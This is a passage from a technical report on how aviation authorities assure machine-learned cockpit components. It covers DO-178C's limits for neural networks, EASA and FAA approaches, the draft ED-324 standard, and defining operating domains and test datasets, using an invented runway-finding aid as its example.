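# Assuring machine-learned components in aircraft cockpits: testing, calibration and monitoring in service

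## Learned components in the cockpit and why ordinary software assurance does not cover them

A learned component is a part of an aircraft system whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Aviation authorities have long judged cockpit software through a process in which the manufacturer specifies what the software must do, builds it to that specification, and shows piece by piece that it matches. This process is part of assurance, which means giving people justified confidence in a product. A learned component fits this process badly because nobody specifies how it gets from its input to its output.

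Manufacturers use machine learning mainly for tasks that are hard to program with hand-written rules, such as interpreting camera images. The Swiss company Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) flight-tested a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image and guides the pilot of a light aircraft towards it, as a backup for GPS and other navigation aids. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the network identified runways both inside and outside its training data.

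Spotting other traffic is a similar problem. Many traffic displays depend on transponders, radios that announce an aircraft's presence, but birds and old gliders don't carry them. PilotEye, which Daedalean has been developing with the US avionics maker Avidyne, uses a neural network to detect such objects in camera images, as Warwick describes in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*. Collecting the training data is expensive. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 air-to-air encounters to train a comparable detector.

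Some learned components estimate a quantity that no sensor measures. A battery has sensors for voltage, current and temperature but none for health. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, lists a model that would infer from battery data that the main battery is failing and switch the avionics to the backup.

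The following example, a runway-finding aid for a light aircraft, is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. A camera behind the windscreen takes ten images a second. For each image, a neural network outputs the pixel positions of the runway's four corners and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Ordinary software uses the corner positions and the camera's mounting angle to calculate how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, and shows the result on a display. When the score is low, the display goes blank. The pilot flies the aeroplane throughout and is free to ignore the aid.

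Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA has agreed with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a low-criticality cruise-altitude adviser. They also expected the first formal approvals from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether any followed. EASA's first AI rules were still a proposal in September 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

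### How engineers train a network and then freeze it

A neural network is a long formula made of small, similar parts. Each part, a neuron, takes some numbers x₁, x₂, … and computes

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the weights w and the bias b are adjustable numbers and φ is a fixed simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

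Paul and colleagues study a very small network of this kind. It uses a picture from a wing-mounted camera to estimate an aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline and the angle of its nose to that line as it rolls along the runway. The network's creators cropped each picture and shrank it to a grid of 8 by 16 grey values, giving 128 inputs. These feed three layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons, followed by the two outputs, for a total of 2,290 weights and biases.

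Nobody chooses those 2,290 numbers. Training starts from arbitrary values and a set of labelled examples, here 179,327 simulator images with the true distance and angle attached. A learning algorithm measures the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the true values,

L = (1/N) Σ ‖f(xₙ) − yₙ‖²

then works out which way to nudge each weight so that L falls, nudges all of them slightly, and repeats. The creators of this network ran 200 passes through the data. Developers normally keep two further sets of examples apart: one for tuning choices such as the number of layers, and one for measuring performance at the end. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, use the term static model for a network whose parameters and structure no longer change after this point. Frozen model means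 the same.

A frozen component does not keep learning in flight, and if the engineers have implemented it properly, it is deterministic. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace described this as "same input, same output every time" on the panel that Evans reports. The manufacturer may later train a better version, but each new version needs its own assurance.

Determinism settles much less than it seems to, because a camera almost never delivers the same image twice. What matters is the output for an image that nobody has tried. The network's creators trained one copy on each of four lighting conditions and one on all four together, and Paul and colleagues report the error of each copy on held-out images:

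| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

(Mean squared error over both outputs combined; lower is better.)

The afternoon network was trained on no images of overcast skies or darkness. Overcast skies did not increase its error, but darkness multiplied it by about 21. Both results are perfectly repeatable, yet there is no practical way to predict either from the network's 2,290 numbers, and it took tests with night images to find the failure. The images come from a simulator and show a single runway, so the sizes of the errors are a poor guide to real approaches, although the mechanism is general.

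Bezzecchi and colleagues would object to the word "unpredictable", pointing out that a network's outputs follow the statistics of its training data and that similar inputs bring consistent responses. This is fair for images close to the training set, but it is hard to decide which images are close. It was easy to guess that night would be a problem, but harder to tell whether low sun on wet concrete or fresh paint on a runway threshold would be.

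### How authorities judge ordinary aircraft software

Ordinary assurance starts with the aircraft and reaches the software late. Safety engineers list each function of a system and ask what would happen in each phase of flight if it stopped or went wrong unnoticed. Each resulting effect on the aircraft and the people aboard is a failure condition, and its severity determines how improbable the condition must be and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system. The development assurance level, or DAL, measures that rigour (FAA documents often write "design assurance level"). The table below lists the levels for large aeroplanes, with the software testing for each in the last column.

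| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | DAL | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | Every condition, shown to change its decision by itself |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, higher crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
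| Minor | Slight loss of margin | 10⁻³ | D | No requirement |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E | No requirement |

Authorities accept higher probabilities for light aircraft but apply the same logic. Suppose the safety assessment of the invented runway aid rates a blank display as minor, since the pilot can look out of the window, and a wrong runway position shown without warning as major. On the large-aeroplane scale, the major rating would mean a target of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and DAL C. The class depends on how the system is used, not on its technology. Paul and colleagues assume a system that steers the aircraft along the runway from camera images. For that system, both lost steering and wrong steering are catastrophic, which puts it at DAL A.

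Engineers can estimate how often a hardware part will wear out or break. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering circumstances arise, and engineers have no accepted way to put a credible rate on mistakes they have not found. Software is therefore given a letter instead of a probability. The more severe the failure condition, the more work the manufacturer must do to find mistakes.

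DO-178C, the industry standard that the FAA and EASA accept for airborne software, lays out that work. Engineers break system requirements into high-level software requirements, and those into low-level ones detailed enough to write code from. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran.

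Measuring structural coverage is a way to catch behaviour that no requirement calls for. Suppose a horn is required to sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not down. The code is one decision with two conditions, and at DAL A three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the height condition true, and only the gear condition true. Now suppose a programmer left in a line that silences the horn in some maintenance mode. No requirement mentions that line, so no test written from the requirements runs it, and the coverage measurement shows that it was never run.

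### Where the method breaks down

The requirement "find the runway" is easy to write but of almost no use to a programmer. A programmer might start by defining a runway as a pale strip whose edges converge towards the horizon, but that definition includes straight roads and excludes grass runways. Snow can also hide half the strip, and a shadow can cut it in two. Each fix to the definition brings new exceptions, with no natural end, which is why a designer would use training data instead.

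In the sample requirements that Paul and colleagues wrote for their runway system, the chain from system requirements to code breaks at the low-level requirements. The system-level requirement is to compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's, and the high-level requirement for the network is nearly identical. At the next level down, DO-178C would expect enough detail to write code, but the sample instead requires the training data to include every known non-adversarial variation that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. This specifies what data to collect without specifying how to compute the angle. Because it covers only known variations, one that nobody thought of falls outside the requirement and probably outside the tests. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the low-level requirements of a learned model are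 the learned algorithm itself, so the designer cannot check them by reasoning that they cover the level above.

Tracing code to requirements does not work well either. The program that runs a network is short, mostly loops that multiply, add and apply φ, and the same program would detect birds if it were loaded with other weights. Its lines therefore trace to the requirement to run the network, not to any requirement about runways. Everything specific to runways is in the weights, and no single weight corresponds to any part of a requirement. Cofer (2023), also of Collins Aerospace, concludes that the traceability objectives are irrelevant to a network. As the FAA notes, engineers can still apply conventional methods to the hardware and software and trace them to the definition of the frozen model. This guards against faults such as an error in moving the network from the training computers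 to the avionics, but it does not show whether the network is good at finding runways.

Structural coverage fails as a check on neural networks because it is so easy to achieve. Every image passes through every layer, so one test image can run every statement in the program, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a single test case can reach 100 per cent. The afternoon network in the table above could have reached full statement coverage on one afternoon picture, with its failure at night still undiscovered. Where φ replaces negative values with zero, a stricter test can require each neuron to be seen both at zero and above it, but a handful of varied images will usually achieve that. Requiring combinations of neuron states does not obviously help either, because a network with only 32 such neurons has 2³², or about four billion, on-off combinations, and none of them corresponds to anything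 in the requirements. The horn's stray line stood out because it was a separate piece of code, whereas a network's unwanted behaviour comes from the same weights as the behaviour its designers wanted.

DO-178C also treats a wrong output as the sign of a mistake to find and remove, whereas a network is expected to have an error rate. Paul and colleagues count a wrong answer to an ordinary but previously unseen image as a failure condition, even when the network meets the standards set for it. The invented aid processes 36,000 images an hour. If it is wrong on one image in a thousand, it makes 36 errors an hour, while its target is one misleading display in 100,000 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an error on one image need not reach the pilot, but DO-178C provides no method for deriving one from the other.

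Not everyone in the industry sees a need for new methods. On the panel that Evans describes, Ford argued that engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever the implementation. He is right about the regulations, which require equipment to perform its intended function and its designers to mitigate failures. The FAA expects those rules to be adequate for frozen models, but it finds the existing software and hardware guidance for meeting them inadequate. Behavioural tests have never been the whole case for software, because they sample a tiny share of the possible inputs. Traces and coverage support the inference from that sample to the rest. A learned component loses little of that support at DAL D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage, but a great deal at DAL A. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), an industry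 review, examined how well existing standards fit machine learning and, by Bezzecchi and colleagues' account, concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

### Validation and calibration

The terms "validation" and "verification" regularly cause confusion between aviation engineers and machine-learning engineers. In aviation, validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones, and verification means checking that the product meets them. In machine learning, a validation set is the examples developers use to tune a model before the final test. A team that reports 99 per cent "validation accuracy" has therefore not validated anything in the aviation sense. It has not verified much either, because it tuned the model to do well on those examples. The separate test set is closer to what an aviation engineer means by verification. Both usages can appear in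 one document. The draft industry standard that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe has a validation process that checks requirements, and it also divides data into training, validation and test sets.

Calibration has at least three meanings. Camera calibration establishes the lens geometry and mounting angle so that software can convert pixels into directions. Confidence calibration adjusts a model's scores to match how often it is right, so that it should be correct on nine in ten of the images it scores at 0.9 (P(correct | score = p) = p). In conformal prediction, a statistical method, calibration means using a batch of held-out examples, called the calibration set, to fix the width of an error margin. A system that is calibrated in one sense may not be calibrated in another. If a knock turns the invented aid's camera half a degree out of line, the computed position of a runway 2 kilometres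 away shifts by about 17 metres. The confidence score can stay at 0.95 because the network still locates the runway's corners correctly in the image.

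## The rules and standards an applicant must satisfy

As of December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has AI-specific regulations in force for cockpit equipment. Applicants must still comply with ordinary airworthiness law and with whatever is agreed for the individual project. EASA records these agreements in certification review items (CRIs) and can impose a special condition, an extra requirement for a product with novel features that the existing rules do not cover. The FAA uses issue papers in much the same way. Both agencies have also published guidance, plans and proposals on AI, but these affect an applicant mainly when the authority writes parts of them into a project document.

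EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, recommends using early meetings to ask what task the system supports, which decisions it may influence and what it should not be used for, before discussing an approval route. For the invented runway aid, the answers might be that it shows how far the aircraft is from the approach path, may influence the choice between landing and going around, and should not be relied on in cloud. The authority would then ask how the manufacturer chose and labelled its data, whether the test evidence covers abnormal conditions, what the pilot's role is when something goes wrong, and how the manufacturer will notice worsening performance in service.

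### EASA's levels and its cap on criticality

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA classifies AI systems by how much of the deciding and acting the human hands over to them. The last column of the table below applies this classification to versions of the invented aid.

| Level | EASA's name | Who decides and acts | Runway aid at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The pilot, using information from the system | Shows distance from the approach path |
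| 1B | Cognitive assistance | The pilot, using suggestions from the system | Also recommends going around |
| 2A | Cooperation | The system can act within a fixed division of tasks; the pilot oversees and can override | Steers back to the path |
| 2B | Collaboration | As 2A, but pilot and system can divide the tasks anew during flight | Takes over steering when the pilot is busy |
| 3A | Advanced automation, safeguarded | The system, while a human monitors remotely | Lands while someone on the ground watches |
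| 3B | Advanced automation, unsupervised | The system alone | Lands with nobody watching |

The same network could be used in every row. EASA's later paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities adds a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information without interacting directly with a user or having any link to a decision. The aid as first described does not qualify for Level 0, because the pilot looks at its display while deciding what to do. It probably belongs at Level 1A.

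Criticality is a separate scale. A 1A display can be DAL C if a wrong reading could mislead the pilot badly enough, and a Level 2 function with trivial consequences could be DAL D. EASA's objectives depend on both scales. Every applicant must do the full "trustworthiness analysis", which describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. Applicants must also assure the model, address human factors, and mitigate the risk that remains because nobody can fully explain the model, but the depth of this work varies. Moving the aid from 1A to 2A would mostly add work on how the pilot and system share tasks, while moving it from DAL D to DAL C would mostly add evidence about the data and the model.

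EASA will at first accept a learned component only if nothing in it needs DAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which a model trains on unlabelled examples, the limit is DAL D. EASA set these limits because it has little operating experience with its own guidance, and because there is not yet an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. The invented aid, at DAL C, is just within the first limit, but the camera-based steering system that Paul and colleagues assume, at DAL A, exceeds it.

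In ordinary systems, designers can sometimes develop a part to a lower level if an independent part would contain its failures. EASA does not allow this among the parts of a learned component, so designers cannot use it to avoid the cap. For example, the aid's designers could not develop the network to DAL D on the grounds that the software packaged with it would catch bad outputs.

The guidance covers models that developers train on the ground, before use. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a strict separation between training and inference, EASA's term for running the finished model on the aircraft. The guidance offers no way to approve a component that keeps learning in flight.

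### The W-shaped process

Conventional aircraft development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from aircraft requirements to systems and parts, then back up, testing each level against the requirements they wrote on the way down. The W-shaped process adds a second V for the model, because engineers must design, train and check it before building it into avionics. The sequence below follows Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of EASA's guidance and the draft industry standard, applied to the runway aid.

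1. Engineers take requirements from the system design and safety assessment and allocate them to the learned component, which is the model plus the processing of its inputs and outputs. They state how accurately it must find the runway's corners and in which conditions (its operational design domain). They also validate these requirements, in the aviation sense.
2. They collect and label images, divide them into training, validation and test sets, and check them against written requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels.
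3. They choose a type of network, train it and tune it. They record the data, software and settings so that anyone can trace a given version of the model back to its origins. EASA requires them to qualify the training tools only if they claim credit for those tools in the safety case.
4. They verify the trained model on independent data. This includes checking that it withstands noise and small changes to the image. The first V ends here.
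5. They convert the model to run on the avionics processor, following DO-178C for software and its counterpart DO-254 for hardware. Conversion often means rounding the weights to fewer digits, so EASA expects a record of each transformation and a demonstration that it did not degrade the model's behaviour.
6. They test the converted model after integration, then verify the whole system against its original requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that tests of a single software or hardware item cannot establish whether the flying model still matches the trained one.

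The two Vs make faults easier to trace. If the aid misplaces a runway that the trained model located correctly, engineers can start by checking the conversion. If the trained model also misplaced it, the fault is in the data, the training or the requirements.

Step 4 contains the most difficult of EASA's objectives, which calls for a quantified bound on generalisation. Such a bound has the form

P(R ≤ R̂ + ε) ≥ 1 − δ

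where R̂ is the error rate measured on the available data, R is the error rate on new inputs from the same conditions, ε is a margin and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. It is easy to produce some bound of this kind. For a complex network, the difficulty is getting ε small enough to matter next to a demanding safety target. EASA funded a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), partly to find practical methods.

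### EASA's proposals and the EU AI Act

Applicants can work from Issue 02 now. EASA may refer to it in a CRI, but says that following it does not guarantee approval. On 3 June 2026 the agency released a Proposed Issue 03 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's release notice (2026), the new issue adds Level 3, as well as symbolic AI (systems built from explicit logic and knowledge) and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A model trained by reinforcement learning need not learn in flight, because developers can train it in a simulator and then freeze it.

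The binding rules are meant to come from two proposals. EASA published the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that EASA had not published its responses as of September. The second proposal is supposed to adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA promised the second proposal for 2026 in its announcement of the first, which Avionics and Testing Innovations reposted as *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, but had not published it as of September. The second proposal matters more for the runway aid because it should bring the framework into the rules that cover aircraft design.

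Much of this work responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. These requirements apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act. It amends the EU's main aviation safety regulation so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. This leaves EASA room to adapt the requirements and keeps certification with the aviation authorities, so an applicant deals with EASA rather than a separate AI regulator.

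Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to delay its high-risk obligations by fixed periods, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that EU sectoral law covers. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The amending law also extends the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), a change its recitals describe as a technical correction. Article 108 sets no separate deadline for manufacturers, so an aircraft applicant's new duties will start when the aviation rules do. The delay probably gives EASA more time to finish those rules.

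### The joint industry standard

EASA expects industry standards to supply much of the detail on how to meet its objectives. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, is writing the main candidate jointly with SAE International. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. If EASA and the FAA both recognise it, applicants could follow one process in Europe and the United States, as they do with DO-178C.

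The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard is still a draft. In a 2025 presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the committee said it was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and lists a meeting on 7 December. Another delay would not be surprising. The companion report on worked use cases, originally planned for the second quarter of 2026, now has a target of June 2027.

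The draft covers only frozen models from supervised learning, at DAL C or below. It leaves out human factors and information security, so even after publication an applicant will need other material for those. Its basic unit is the machine-learning constituent, a bounded set of models and data processing that engineers assure as a whole. For the runway aid, this would include the network, the software that resizes each image, and the software that converts the network's outputs into corner positions.

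The committee holds that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. These positions are compatible if the requirement includes a tolerated error rate. A network that is wrong on one image in a thousand then counts as correct if the requirement allows one error in five hundred. This avoids the conflict with DO-178C over wrong outputs, but whether a model qualifies then depends heavily on whoever sets the rate.

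### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA settles the method of compliance project by project. An issue paper sets out the novel feature, the FAA's position and the applicant's, and the two sides revise it until they agree. For its cruise-altitude adviser, Collins Aerospace began with a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and its test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agreed method became an approved issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. Collins chose a DAL D function so that both sides could work out the evidence with little at stake.

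In its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The manufacturer can assure learned AI before it flies. Learning AI has no single version to assure, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA thinks this may need new regulations, for instance for repeated certification, and gives the subject low priority. It sets no cap like EASA's but encourages applicants to start at low criticality. In 2024 it thought harmonised methods for high-criticality learned AI might be possible in three to five years.

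The FAA has told industry which properties of a trained model it considers important, and it expects applicants to write requirements for each and then show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six. For the runway aid they would mean roughly the following:

- precision: how closely the predicted corners match the labelled ones
- behaviour: what the network outputs inside its operating conditions and outside them
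- expected error: a statistical estimate of the error on new images
- level of confidence: a statistical measure of how good a given output is
- sensitivity: how far the corners move when the image changes slightly
- data completeness: whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs

The roadmap also mentions a more general framework the FAA is exploring with NASA. Under it, an applicant would argue that the intended behaviour is the right one ("intent"), that the product does what was intended ("correctness"), and that anything else in the product has no unacceptable effect ("innocuity"). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI. The stray line in the landing-gear horn was a simple example of an innocuity problem.

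The FAA is slower to issue common policy. It planned to distil groups of issue papers into position papers by early 2026, but gave no date for advisory circulars, its usual form of general guidance. On 28 September 2026, it had no draft aircraft-certification policy on any subject open for comment, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. Congress was still considering the bill in August.

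### Where the approaches conflict

Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach top-down and the FAA's bottom-up. The two approaches overlap in practice, since EASA also works through project documents and the FAA also supports a common standard, but the agencies differ over what has to come first.

EASA wants objectives and terminology in place before the first approvals, so that applicants can see early what it will expect. The FAA's position is, in effect, that nobody knows enough yet to write them. It argues in its roadmap that the necessary evidence varies too much between applications for a single guideline to be feasible, and that working from real projects keeps the criteria realistic. EASA gives this argument some support by acknowledging in its own paper that current technology may not meet some of its objectives. But the FAA concedes that its method also has a drawback, because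 uncertainty about acceptable methods makes it harder to bring products to market. An agreement with one company is of limited help to the next unless the terms become public, so Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to publish detailed papers for common uses. They also warn that separate approval efforts could make some products uneconomic. The agencies' leaders now plan regular joint reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

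The FAA's objection to the draft standard, ED-324, seems more fundamental. It worries that the standard concentrates on the development process and too little on the finished model. A careful process can still produce a bad model. But records of how the developers chose their data give a reason to trust the model on images that nobody tested. Both approaches can miss an operating condition that everyone forgot, as with the network from the previous section that trained only on afternoon images. A good process would have called for night images only if someone had listed night among the operating conditions, and a test of the finished model would have exposed the failure only if it had included night images.

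Some in industry doubt that low-criticality components need anything new. Kyle Ford's argument for judging a feature by its behaviour is most persuasive at DAL D. The FAA partly agrees. It warns against burdens that would stop companies gaining experience at low levels, and it has proposed an industry standard for validating some learned models as "black boxes", by their inputs and outputs alone. Yet Collins still had to supply new kinds of evidence about data and training for a DAL D adviser, and that was a favourable case. Its network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could presumably calculate the right answer for any input. No algorithm supplies the right answer for an arbitrary photograph of a runway, so the Collins case does not show that camera systems will be as easy.

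The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations across Europe, objects to giving AI any operational authority. This position would allow Level 1 on EASA's scale but exclude Levels 2 and 3. EASA answers that at Level 2 the pilot can override the system at any time and remains accountable. The FAA would treat most of this as a question about automation in general, since autopilots have long flown aircraft under a pilot's supervision. But an override only helps if the pilot notices the error in time, and EASA itself warns that people may trust a system too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Experiments can measure how often pilots notice, and the results could differ considerably between a system that steers and one that only advises.

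## Defining the operating conditions and collecting data to match them

Nobody can write down how to recognise a runway, so the applicant lists the conditions in which the aid has to recognise one and collects images to match. The list and the images together take the place of the missing requirement. The list is therefore very important, because the tests will probably miss any condition it omits.

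### From the pilot's task to the pixels

EASA asks for a concept of operations, an operational domain and an ODD, but lets the applicant decide how to write them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for writing them.

The concept of operations describes the system from its users' point of view. It covers how they do the job today, what the new system would change and why, and how tasks would be divided between the person and the machine. It also includes step-by-step scenarios, including some outside the conditions the system was designed for. One scenario for the invented runway aid might follow an ordinary approach on a clear afternoon. In another, the aircraft might fly into a rain shower 1.5 kilometres from the runway, the display goes blank, and the pilot goes around.

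The operational domain lists the conditions in which the whole system should work. The 2025 preprint of the same paper sorts them into scenery (such as runways and terrain), environment (such as weather and light) and moving objects. Each entry includes or excludes something. For example, one entry includes paved runways and another excludes snow-covered runways.

The ODD does the same for the learned component alone. Carmakers use "ODD" for the operating conditions of the whole system, which EASA calls the operational domain, so the two uses are easy to confuse. EASA's ODD has to be more detailed because engineers use it to specify data. It gives the range and expected distribution of each parameter, and engineers trace each parameter back to the operational domain where they can.

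The operational domain is described in terms such as weather and distance, but a network receives pixels, so the hard part is translating the description into requirements on images. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a runway detector. It starts with the set of all images a camera could capture during a landing, which is correct but too broad to be useful, and narrows it down.

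Geometry is the easy part. If an image is W pixels wide and spans an angle θ, an object of width w at distance d fills roughly

n = f · w / d pixels, where f = (W/2) / tan(θ/2)

Suppose the invented aid's camera has 1,024 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, so its focal length f is about 887 pixels. A runway 20 metres wide then spans about 59 pixels at 300 metres but only 6 at 3 kilometres. Engineers can check directly whether a dataset contains runways at all the apparent widths in between.

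Weather has no such formula, so Cappi and colleagues suggest translating it into ranges of brightness and contrast, with a written justification. They also sort visual features by how much a person relies on them. A runway must have its four-sided shape and main markings. Tyre marks help, but some runways have few. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. The data should therefore include runways without tyre marks and vegetation of various colours.

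### An ODD for the runway aid

The table below is a possible ODD for the invented aid. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Parameter | Range | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the start of the runway | 300 m to 3 km | No more than 2 km when visibility is below 8 km |
| Glide path angle (the aircraft's elevation seen from the touchdown point) | 2.5° to 4.5° | 2.8° to 4.0° within 1 km |
| Sun angle (between the sun and the camera's line of sight) | 15° or more | 30° or more if the lens is over 1% obscured |
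| Visibility | 5 km or more | See distance |
| Runway markings | Centreline and number, at least half the paint intact | Paint condition matters only within 1.5 km, since the markings are too small to make out beyond that |
| Lens contamination | Up to 3% of the image obscured | See sun angle |

Real ODDs have dependencies too. LARD is an open dataset of runway images from a group of French companies and research institutes. Its second version, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), allows the aircraft to bank by up to 30 degrees at 4.5 to 6 kilometres from the runway, but by only 10 degrees within 2.5 kilometres. Dependencies matter for data collection because a dataset can cover every row of the table and still contain no picture taken through a slightly dirty lens with the sun at 35 degrees.

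The number of such combinations grows fast. Dividing distance and sun angle into four bands each and the other four parameters into three gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, before removing those that the dependencies exclude. Adding season, terrain, runway surface and bank angle, at four bands each, raises that total to 331,776, which is more than any flight-test budget covers.

Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. The six parameters have 166 such pairs and, leaving the exclusions aside, 25 well-chosen combinations can cover them all. These tests would catch a network that fails when the sun is low and the lens is dirty, but could miss one that fails only when the paint is also worn. The developer should therefore add combinations that look dangerous on physical grounds. Glare, dirt and worn paint all reduce the contrast of the runway's edges, so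 that triple is a better candidate than a random one. Cappi and colleagues also recommend testing whole scenarios, such as an aircraft pointing sideways into a crosswind and straightening before touchdown, because the parameters don't vary independently in real flights.

### Complete, representative and correctly labelled

A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its important characteristics have about the same distribution as they will have in service. EASA (2024) presented these definitions at a conference on its MLEAP research project. The two properties can conflict. If one approach in a thousand has the sun near the edge of the permitted range, a representative set of 2,000 approaches contains about two of them. Adding 200 more with the sun in that position makes the dataset more complete but less representative.

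The first version of *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) placed the simulated aircraft mostly near the middle of each range, where real approaches tend to be. The second, by Bougacha and colleagues, drew positions uniformly, which samples the edges as densely as the centre.

A developer can use a deliberately unbalanced test set and correct for it afterwards. If band k accounts for a share pₖ of real operations and the measured error rate there is eₖ, the expected error rate in service is

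e = Σ pₖ eₖ

The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends representing conditions in the proportions expected in operation when measuring operational performance. Suppose the aid is wrong on 0.1 per cent of images in ordinary light and 5 per cent in low sun, and low sun makes up 2 per cent of operations. The error rate weighted by these shares is about 0.2 per cent, whereas a test set split evenly between the two conditions would give 2.55 per cent. The weighted rate is only as accurate as the estimates of the shares, which have to be made from weather records and traffic data.

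Labels also need checking. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners and found it typically wrong by a few metres, sometimes more where airports had repainted the markings. For the invented aid, a sideways error of 3 metres shifts a corner by about 9 pixels at 300 metres and 1 pixel at 3 kilometres. The LARD team corrected the positions separately for each source of images. They took a picture from directly above each runway end, discarded unusable pictures by hand, used a trained detector to find the corners, and converted the pixel positions back into coordinates. Wrong labels are especially awkward when the training and test sets share them, because a network that learns the error will score well on the test.

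### Keeping the test images separate

The test set must also be independent of the images used for training and tuning. This is easy to get wrong with video, because successive images are taken so close together. On an approach from 3 kilometres to 300 metres at 35 metres a second, the invented aid's camera takes about 770 images, one every 3.5 metres.

Suppose the developer films one approach to each of 50 runways and sends a random fifth of the 38,500 images to the test set. The chance that the frame immediately before or after a given test image is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. The test then mostly measures how well the network handles images nearly identical to those it was trained on. If the network errs on one image in a thousand from familiar approaches and one in fifty from new runways, it will make about 8 errors on the 7,700 test images. If the developer had instead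 reserved all the images from ten runways for the test, the same number of images would have produced about 154 errors. The second figure is the relevant one for a pilot approaching a runway that is not in the training data. Even then, 7,700 images of ten runways are much weaker evidence than 7,700 images that each show a different runway, which matters when calculating how large a test must be.

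The same mistake between the training and tuning sets leads the developer to choose the network that memorises best. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) therefore splits LARD's images by whole runway. Bougacha and colleagues split by airport, with about half the airports in each set. This is safer because parallel runways share the same terminal, roads and hills.

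A test set that was properly separated from the training data can still lose its independence later. A developer who studies the test failures, collects images to fix them and runs the same test again has started to use the test set for tuning. The final score should come from images that played no part in those fixes.

### What MLEAP found

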